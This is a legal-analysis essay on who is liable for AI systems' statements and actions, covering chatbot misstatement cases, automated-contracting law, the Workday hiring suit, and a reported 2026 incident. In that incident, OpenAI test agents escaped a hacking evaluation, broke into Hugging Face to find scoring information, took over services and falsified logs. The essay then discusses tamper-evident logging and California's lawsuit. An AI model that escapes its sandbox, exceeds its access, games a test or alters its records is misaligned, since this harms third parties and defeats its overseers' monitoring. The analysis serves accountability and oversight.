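Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement price, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. (The two fares listed in the ruling add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so Moffatt seems to have been slightly underpaid.) Air Canada might have done better with more evidence. It relied on the conditions in its tariff without producing them, and it gave no figure for the bereavement fare. Rivers inferred that the airline's records would not have helped its case and accepted the C$380 each way that an employee had quoted to Moffatt by telephone.

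The decision has limited authority because courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions without learning what kind of chatbot it was. In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman calls the ruling an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. That seems right, since Rivers would presumably have reached the same result if the error had been on an ordinary web page.

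### The 100,000 yuan promise in Hangzhou

Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first lawsuit over a generative AI 'hallucination'"), describe a case in which a chatbot's output included a promise of money. A user named Liang registered for the general-purpose chatbot in March 2025, after accepting its user agreement. On 29 June he asked about applying to a university, and the reply contained false information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated that the campus existed and generated an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong. After he pasted in the university's own admissions information, the chatbot's output acknowledged the error and included a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

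He did, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that had developed the model and ran the application. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, the judgment had not been published by February 2026. Accounts of the reasoning therefore come from the court's summary and press reports.

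Liang's better-known argument was that the company had to keep the promise. In Chinese civil law that depends on a "declaration of intent", a statement by which a person means to create legal consequences, such as an offer or an acceptance. The court held that the AI could not make one because it is not a civil subject, meaning a person or organisation that can hold rights and duties. It then gave four reasons why the promise was not the company's declaration either:

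- Because the AI is not a civil subject, it could not be the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey an intention of its own.
- Ordinary social understanding and business practice did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had outwardly agreed to be bound by what the model generated.

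The chatbot's lack of civil status is a weak reason on its own, because a vending machine is not a civil subject either, yet its owner sells the drinks. The second reason, if judges applied it strictly, would let a company avoid commitments merely by replacing scripted answers, which it plainly intends, with a generative model, whose particular sentences it never intends. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, reported this part of the ruling as a finding that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. That version is easier to defend, because a company could still be bound if it did authorise a chatbot to make offers.

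Liang also argued that the false information had wronged him. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so he had to prove fault. If it had been a product, its maker would have been strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. The court reasoned that a chatbot has no specific use for which its quality could be tested, that its text is not normally highly dangerous, and that the provider cannot foresee or control each answer. It also thought strict liability might hold back the industry.

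According to Song and Wu, the court then set out three duties of care. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings where serious interests are at stake. It must also use standard industry technical measures to make answers more accurate. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case, describes the first as a duty of result, so that generating prohibited content is itself fault, and the third as a duty of means.

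The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The court found that the company had taken reasonable care. Liang produced no evidence of a missed application or any other loss, and the court found that the error had not materially affected his decisions about where to apply.

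### Why Moffatt won and Liang lost

The outcomes differed partly because the claims did. Moffatt did not have to show that the airline intended anything, because a careless statement is enough for negligent misrepresentation. Liang wanted the court to enforce a promise. He also made a claim over false information, which resembles Moffatt's, but it would probably have failed in British Columbia too because he could not show any loss, whereas Moffatt could show the exact amount.

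The two cases differ in the purpose for which each company offered its chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot existed to answer customers' questions about Air Canada, and an airline knows its own refund policy better than anyone. The Chinese company's chatbot would answer questions about anything, and the company had no special knowledge of a university's campuses, so users had less reason to rely on it for those facts. The distinction between developer and deployer, which matters in many AI disputes, explains little here because both companies deployed their chatbots, though the Chinese company also developed its own.

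That explanation does not cover the promise of compensation, since a company is the authority on whether it will pay its own customers. Liang's difficulty there was that the promise was hard to believe. Airlines sometimes refund part of a fare, and a 90-day limit is the sort of condition they set, but few people would believe that a company had decided to pay 100,000 yuan for one wrong answer about a university, especially when the offer appeared in the middle of an argument with its chatbot.

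Warnings helped the Chinese company, but it is less clear that they would have helped Air Canada. Rivers mentioned no warning on the airline's chatbot, only the link to the correct policy, and held that customers need not double-check one part of a website against another. A notice that answers may contain errors would have made Moffatt's reliance less reasonable. But an airline that invites customers to ask a chatbot about fares while telling them not to rely on the answers is taking little care over accuracy. The Hangzhou court might well have agreed, because it considered what the service was used for when deciding what care was reasonable, and set a higher standard for chatbots that give medical or psychological help.

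### Software as its user's instrument

American law covered automated dealings long before generative chatbots. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the terms, and an electronic agent can form one with an individual. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a party also cannot challenge a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound.

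The two statutes remove the objection that no human was involved, but they do not by themselves make every automated act the company's. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. According to the official commentary, this includes acts of the person's electronic agent, since the software is that person's tool. A shop is therefore bound when its website accepts an order at three in the morning, but not when a criminal copies the website and takes orders through the copy, because the copy is the criminal's tool.

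An electronic agent is not a legal agent under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, the legal consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument. Under this approach, the Hangzhou company could not have avoided liability merely because it did not expect the chatbot's promise. But an American judge would then ask whether a reasonable person would have taken the promise as a serious offer, and Liang would probably have lost on that question.

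### Attribution in the UNCITRAL Model Law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes that countries can enact, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The UN General Assembly recommended it to states that December. It covers any computer system that can act without human review, including systems with unpredictable output, but only when somebody uses the system to form or perform a contract. In its accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

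Article 7 deals with attribution in this order:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies between them. They might write it into a framework contract or accept it in a trading platform's rules, and it could rely on signed records of what each AI agent may do.
2. Without such an agreement, the action is attributable to the person who used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade. That person need not have known about the particular action.
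3. An unexpected outcome is not, on its own, a reason to refuse attribution.
4. Other law decides the consequences, such as whether a contract exists or who owes damages.

The person in the second step can be someone other than the company that runs the software. A shop that sells through an outside provider's system is still the user, and UNCITRAL leaves any claim the shop has against the provider to other law. The guide also does not change agency law, so a broker who uses a system for a client can be the user while the client is bound.

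Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, a party cannot rely on an action of the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or ought to have known, that it was unexpected. The parties can agree otherwise. Article 10 adds that using an automated system does not in itself excuse anyone from obeying the law.

If China had enacted these provisions, the chatbot's promise to Liang would have raised a difficult question at the second step, because Liang was also using the chatbot and nobody was using it to offer compensation. The company still had the stronger link, because it had deployed the system and controlled its settings. Even if the court had attributed the promise to the company, Article 8 would probably have defeated the claim. The company knew that the model made things up, but it could argue that it had no reason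 to expect an offer of 100,000 yuan, and Liang ought to have realised that the offer was a fluke.

This route is better than the Hangzhou court's because it reaches the same result without suggesting that a generative model's words belong to nobody, and it protects a customer who had no reason to doubt what the chatbot said. Moffatt's claim was for careless advice, not breach of contract, so the Model Law would not have governed it. If a similar customer did sue in contract, an airline relying on Article 8 would have to show that the customer should have doubted an ordinary refund offer.

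### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

Some contract rules depend on what a party knew. In common-law countries, a buyer who knows that the seller wrote a price by mistake generally cannot enforce it. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for cases where software acted for a party. It would have treated the system's programming and the circumstances of its launch as evidence of the party's state of mind, but the drafters left the matter to judges. Singapore's Court of Appeal had already addressed the question in 2020, in Quoine v B2C2.

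Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using a program designed by Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine stopped its own software from placing new orders, and the market on the exchange thinned out. Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, to apply when the program lacked enough market data. The market rate was about 0.04. Quoine's system then automatically bought ether to close the positions of customers who seemed to owe too much, and matched those purchases with B2C2's orders. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

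Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. Since programs had made the trades, the judges needed a person whose knowledge they could examine. The majority chose the programmer, Boonen, because B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. They considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had set the price as a precaution and had not expected that somebody would accept it only by mistake, so B2C2 won on the contract.

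Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who learned of the circumstances would have concluded, and he thought such a trader would have recognised a fundamental error at once.

The majority's approach works only if somebody programmed the behaviour. Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent buys components, and a misplaced decimal point makes a supplier's listed price far too low. The agent compares the price with old invoices, logs it as a probable error and orders fifty thousand units. A human buyer who did this would know of the mistake, so the supplier could escape the contract. But the manufacturer's staff gave the agent only a budget and a list of parts, and the developer's engineers trained a general model and had never heard of the supplier. If only a programmer's knowledge counts, nobody knew of the mistake, and the manufacturer can hold the supplier to the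 contract.

The time limits in the majority's test are also hard to apply to AI agents. Boonen's program stayed as he had written it, so the judges could look at what he knew up to the trades. An AI agent may keep notes, read new documents and run on a model that the developer has since updated. It may receive the information that matters minutes before the contract, when no programmer is involved. *Meridian* does not resolve this problem either.

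Judges could examine the people who set the agent's goal and limits and were supposed to watch it. This would catch a company that designed an agent to look for other people's errors, or that kept running one after learning that it exploited them, but not the manufacturer in the example. Mance's approach would catch the manufacturer, because it depends on what a reasonable buyer would have realised from the information available. Article 8 of the Model Law would also help the supplier if the faulty list came from an automated system. Judges could go further and treat the entry in the agent's log as something the manufacturer knew, much as a company may have notice of an unopened letter that arrived at its office. But a system may generate thousands of speculative notes, and a company should not be treated as knowing about all of them. Mance's approach seems the most workable, although it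 comes from a dissent and does not bind courts even in Singapore.

### Workday and the employers' hiring decisions

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies recruiting software to employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Mobley, who is Black and over forty and has anxiety and depression, says he has applied since 2017 for more than a hundred jobs with employers that use the software and been rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 in the morning.

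The federal laws on discrimination in hiring bind employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin accepted that Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found workers for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held that a company can be liable as one if an employer has delegated a traditional employer's function to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. On Mobley's allegations, which she had to assume were true at that stage, the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than only applying criteria that the employers had set.

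Workday replied that the word "agent" makes employers liable for their agents but does not make the agents themselves liable. Lin thought the wording of the statutes contradicted this. Workday also cited an appeal ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable. Lin found that the ruling did not apply, because Workday is not an individual with limited means and because its customers allegedly did not control the tools closely enough to make a claim against Workday redundant.

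She tested the argument with a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer conceded that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew. In that case, nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be.

Lin added that the statutes draw no distinction between delegating work to "an automated agent versus a live human one". In her analysis, the legal agent is Workday, a company that applicants can sue, and the software is its means of doing the work. Her remark therefore does not imply that software can be a legal agent, which would contradict the Restatement. Employers still cannot avoid liability by handing hiring to someone else. An AI agent's vendor could face a similar claim if a deployer delegates a decision to the vendor and the relevant law covers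 agents, but a vendor does not become a legal agent merely by selling a tool.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard Mobley had to meet a "low bar". Three more named plaintiffs have joined him. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe a June 2026 ruling that let claims under California employment law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability, but Lin held that under California law an employer's agent is directly liable for its own regulated activities on the employer's behalf.

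By September 2026 the plaintiffs were also seeking class status, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The hearing on both matters is set for 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone or whether Workday was the employers' agent.

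In its November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday disputes that employers delegated hiring decisions to it. It describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and says recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. Each customer, it says, chose whether to switch on the three challenged features and how to set them up. Workday also argues that for most people in the age group, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

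That last comparison shows little, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for similar candidates by race, age and disability. The point about configuration is stronger. If a recruiter read and rejected an application without seeing any score, the employer had delegated nothing to Workday. Lin's reasoning fits well if the system rejected the applicant before anyone looked. To show which happened, the plaintiffs will need records of which features each employer had switched on and what happened to each application before a recruiter opened it.

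## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: how logs identified the source

The job applicants suing Workday know whose software they are complaining about but lack records of what it did. In July 2026, by contrast, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, had thousands of records of what an intruder had done in its systems but did not know who the intruder was. It found out because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, searched its own systems and then acknowledged that the intruder was a large group of its AI agents.

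### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed the whole operation on an autonomous AI agent system. The system had reached some internal datasets and taken several credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give access to services. From more than 17,000 logged events, Hugging Face could tell that the software resembled tools that security researchers use, but not which model was running it. It wrongly suspected either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions.

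On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified the source of the intrusion as two of its own models: GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and a more capable unreleased model. Its staff had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can turn software flaws into working attacks, and had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass. According to OpenAI, no human directed them to do so.

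Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who held the records |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training at OpenAI reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity | OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue | OpenAI |
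| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service and shut it down; testing resumes two days later | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI |
| 9–13 July | Agents take over an outside machine and use it to break into Hugging Face | OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside machine |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data | Both companies |
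| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to an ExploitGym run | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect the incidents | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models | Public |

### Where the 17,600 actions came from

At the end of July, Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Much of the detail came from a third party's machine. A customer of the cloud provider Modal had left an application open to the internet, and the agents had taken it over and run the campaign from there. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine and then matched them with records from its own servers.

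The two sets of logs are stronger evidence together than either would have been alone. The agents had full control of the borrowed machine, so its logs could have been incomplete or false, and Hugging Face's servers recorded only what reached them. To fake an action that appears in both, someone would have had to falsify records in both places.

### Two accounts of how OpenAI found out

In its first announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the state's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

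OpenAI's technical report supports part of each version. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, and staff traced it, without help, to an ExploitGym run, but they did not yet connect it to Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised what had happened.

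OpenAI discovered on its own that its agents were misbehaving, and learned with Hugging Face's help whom they had attacked. The complaint treats these as one discovery. Its broader allegation, that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs, is better supported. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that nobody had yet understood the wider implications when testing resumed in July. The leaders handling the July outage did not know the significance of what an internal team had seen in May.

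All of this evidence about what OpenAI knew, and when, comes from OpenAI. California says the company answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour. A judge may eventually see the internal alerts and messages, but until then outsiders have to rely on the company's chronology.

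### What Hugging Face could have proved alone

The alert of 19 July came from an attack on OpenAI's systems which, according to OpenAI, had no part in the events that led to the break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have gone off, and OpenAI might have remained one of the customers worried about their data.

Hugging Face would still have had some good clues. Besides the server name, the only customer content that the intruder opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. From its own logs, Hugging Face could have proved the break-in, its dates and its extent, and shown that software had done the work, but proving who was behind it would have been much harder. The server name could have come from an OpenAI test that had gone wrong, but a criminal could also have planted it, or broken into OpenAI and worked from there. ExploitGym's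 paper and code are public, so anybody might have been running the test. Investigators who trusted the account records would have accused bystanders, because the agents had used Hugging Face users' credentials that had leaked online.

Police or a court could have required Modal and the other companies to hand over connection records, which might have led back to OpenAI's network. That would probably have been enough for a judge to order OpenAI to produce its logs. Without those logs, no outsider could have shown which models took part, or whether OpenAI's staff had ordered the attack or started a test that led to it by accident. Many of the rules on responsibility depend on that distinction.

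Schneier says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the attack might have caused a similar crisis, because a foreign government would have been an obvious suspect. Only eight months earlier, Anthropic had blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for a campaign run by agents.

An admission is strong evidence because people rarely confess to something that will get them sued. But SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that a story about an escaped model also advertises how powerful the model is. It advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody corroborated it. Hugging Face's records and an outside investigation have since corroborated the main facts.

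### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited two non-profits to study its agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

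The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators therefore could not examine when OpenAI knew, which is the point it and California dispute.

OpenAI supplied all the data. It first provided about 285 transcripts, which are records of individual agents' actions and generated reasoning, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied a much broader set. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could request more data, and often got it, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had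 blocked access to it.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and cut some background on how it had trained the main model. The investigators kept the right to say whether important information was missing, and they say in their opening statement that none is, except where the text notes it. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on drafts. They admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions. A court would not normally let one party edit an expert's report this way, but the investigators disclosed the arrangement, and their report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI.

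The transcripts contained information that Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs. Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 agents in the attack, roughly 95 per cent of them running on the unreleased model, whereas Hugging Face had written about "the agent". The transcripts also suggest that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, although Hugging Face had inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions.

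Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. They describe the cases as small and obvious, but cannot rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs given to its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors were given different records from the ones the investigators received.

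The investigation had other weaknesses. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but cannot rule it out. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate it. Because nobody could read so much text in six days, they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

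A log's value as evidence depends on its independence from the system it records. By that measure, the best evidence in the case is the match between the credentials that OpenAI found in the outside account and those that Hugging Face had already replaced. The two companies had different interests and identified the credentials separately, so an agent would have had to deceive both to fake the match. The transcripts and the agents' messages are far more detailed but less independent.

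### Logging as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for high-risk AI systems, which Article 12 says must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The logs must make it possible to spot risks and monitor how the system is working. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

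Under Articles 19 and 26, the developer and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The developer must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

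A six-month minimum for keeping logs can run out before anyone sues. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023 over rejections going back to 2017, and under such a minimum the logs of most of those applications could lawfully have been deleted by then. OpenAI's agents first tried to get out through the company's internal software service on 8 May 2026, and California sued on 16 November, six months and eight days later.

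A legal dispute can extend the period. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI about the incident. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that they demanded that OpenAI preserve its evidence. American judges can penalise a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep. But such a demand helps only if the victim knows whom to send it to, and Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI told it.

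The Act also leaves the logs with the companies. Regulators can demand them with a reasoned request, but these articles give victims no right to see them. The articles also do not require anyone to store a copy elsewhere or to protect the logs from alteration by their owner. Bosnia faced the same difficulty with Serbia's edited defence records, and judges do not have to draw inferences against a party that withholds evidence.

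The widest gap in the AI Act's logging requirements concerns states, because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The Act would therefore require no logs from an army's Kargu-2 or an intelligence service's hacking agents, although those are the systems most likely to raise a question of state responsibility. An army may keep its own logs, but it has little reason to show them to the state it attacked.

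The logging duties would not have covered OpenAI's test even if they had already applied. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, and an agent taking a hacking test is not on the high-risk list. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to document and report serious incidents, but that duty does not require logs.

### Tamper-evident logs and outside custody

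Cryptography can make it hard to alter a log undetected. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can practically construct different data with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint. If the entries are m₁, m₂, m₃ and H is the hash function, then h₁ = H(m₁), h₂ = H(h₁, m₂) and h₃ = H(h₂, m₃). Editing m₂ changes h₂, which changes h₃ and every later fingerprint, so the last fingerprint depends on every entry up to that point.

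A company that controls the entire chain can still cheat by changing an entry and recalculating every fingerprint after it. To prevent this, it has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. Suppose a timestamping service receives h₁₀₀₀ at noon. The company can no longer rewrite any of the first thousand entries undetected, because the recalculated h₁₀₀₀ wouldn't match the one the service holds. The service never sees the entries, so the company doesn't give away trade secrets.

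Chrome and Safari already rely on a related method for the certificates that prove a website's identity. They accept a certificate only if its issuer has submitted it to public logs, which arrange the certificates' fingerprints in a tree. About twenty fingerprints are enough to prove that a particular entry is in a tree of a million, so a checker does not need the whole log.

With outside custody, a second organisation receives the full log entries as the system produces them. This protects the logs against deletion as well as editing. It also exposes more sensitive information, because an AI agent's logs may contain passwords, customers' data and the developer's methods, and the custodian becomes an attractive target for thieves.

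| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| A company's ordinary log | What the company's records now show, which is most persuasive when it counts against the company | That nobody has edited or shortened the log |
| A hash chain that the company keeps alone | That nobody has changed an entry without recalculating the rest | That the company has not rebuilt the chain |
| A hash chain with fingerprints held outside | That the entries existed by a certain time and have not changed since | What the entries were, if the company deletes them |
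| A full copy held outside | What the entries were, even if the company deletes its own | That the entries were true or complete when they arrived |
| The log of a victim or a service provider | What reached its own systems | Who was running the agent, or why |

Neither method corrects a false entry, so if an agent falsifies a record before it enters the chain, the chain preserves the false version. To reduce that risk, the records have to come from a separate system that the agent cannot reach, such as the gateway that carries all its network traffic. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over some of the systems around them, so physical or organisational separation matters more than the mathematics behind either method.

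A sealed log would settle part of the substation case, in which the security firm maintains that staff asked the agent only for a survey. If the firm had sent a fingerprint of the log to an outside service every minute, investigators could check that nobody had rewritten the recorded instruction after the shutdown. They could not rule out a second instruction sent through an account that the firm did not log. They also could not tell from the log alone who gave the recorded instruction, unless the agent carried a delegation credential, a signed record of who authorised it. Evidence of the neighbouring government's involvement would be in the firm's messages and payments, which the AI Act's logging rules do not cover.

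## California v. OpenAI: a company's liability when nobody gave the order

OpenAI accepts that its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 but says nobody told them to do it. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company. The law on who must pay is fairly clear when a person breaks in, but Stan (2026) wrote in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, a few weeks after the attack, that nobody was quite sure who must pay when an AI agent acts without orders. Several of the usual legal routes fail here because they require a person who intended the wrong or an employee who committed it, but the two Bonta chose require neither.

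### What California claims

Bonta filed the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business; OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company; and "Does 1-100", placeholders that let the state add people or companies later. The complaint's opening paragraphs refer to all of them as "OpenAI", but the state will eventually have to show what each one did, because an American parent organisation is not liable for a subsidiary's actions merely because it controls the subsidiary.

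The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants orders that make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, the return of money it obtained improperly, the surrender of profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

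If each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint counted as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But judges can count misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI's assurances about safety could therefore cost it much more than the attack. The suit does not claim damages for Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own case to seek them.

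Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT was much broader. It had ten counts, including negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026), and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General alleged that Altman had personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies. That case concerns a product on sale to the public, whereas Bonta's mainly concerns tests that OpenAI ran in private.

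### "OpenAI's attack"

California Attorney General Rob Bonta describes the same events in two ways. In some passages he treats the break-in as OpenAI's own act, and in others he faults OpenAI for how it ran and monitored its tests. The table gives the main examples from his opening paragraphs.

| Passage | Whose conduct it describes |
|---|---|
| "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" lasted about two and a half days | The company's, as if it had attacked Hugging Face itself |
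| Others have identified "similar attacks by OpenAI's autonomous agents" | The agents', though they belong to OpenAI |
| OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment | The company's, in deciding to run the test |
| OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped | The company's, in failing to monitor |
| The attack was "the predictable result of an internal culture" | The company's, in putting growth before safety |
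| OpenAI "has lost control" of its agents over 80 times | The agents', acting against the company's wishes |

Taken literally, the first and last descriptions are hard to reconcile, since a company that has lost control of its software is not using it to carry out an attack. The first also fits badly with another allegation, that swarms of agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, because it would imply that OpenAI attacked itself.

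The inconsistency probably doesn't weaken the case, because neither claim requires a judge to treat the break-in as OpenAI's own act. The practices Bonta calls unfair are the testing and the public assurances, and people were responsible for both. He similarly told the press that the people who "create and operate these machines" must accept responsibility for their actions (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal).

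### Unfair competition

The allegation that OpenAI misled people looks like the strongest part of the case. A Californian prosecutor has to prove only that the public was likely to be deceived, not that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. Headwaters Wire's AI-assisted summary, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), reports a further allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

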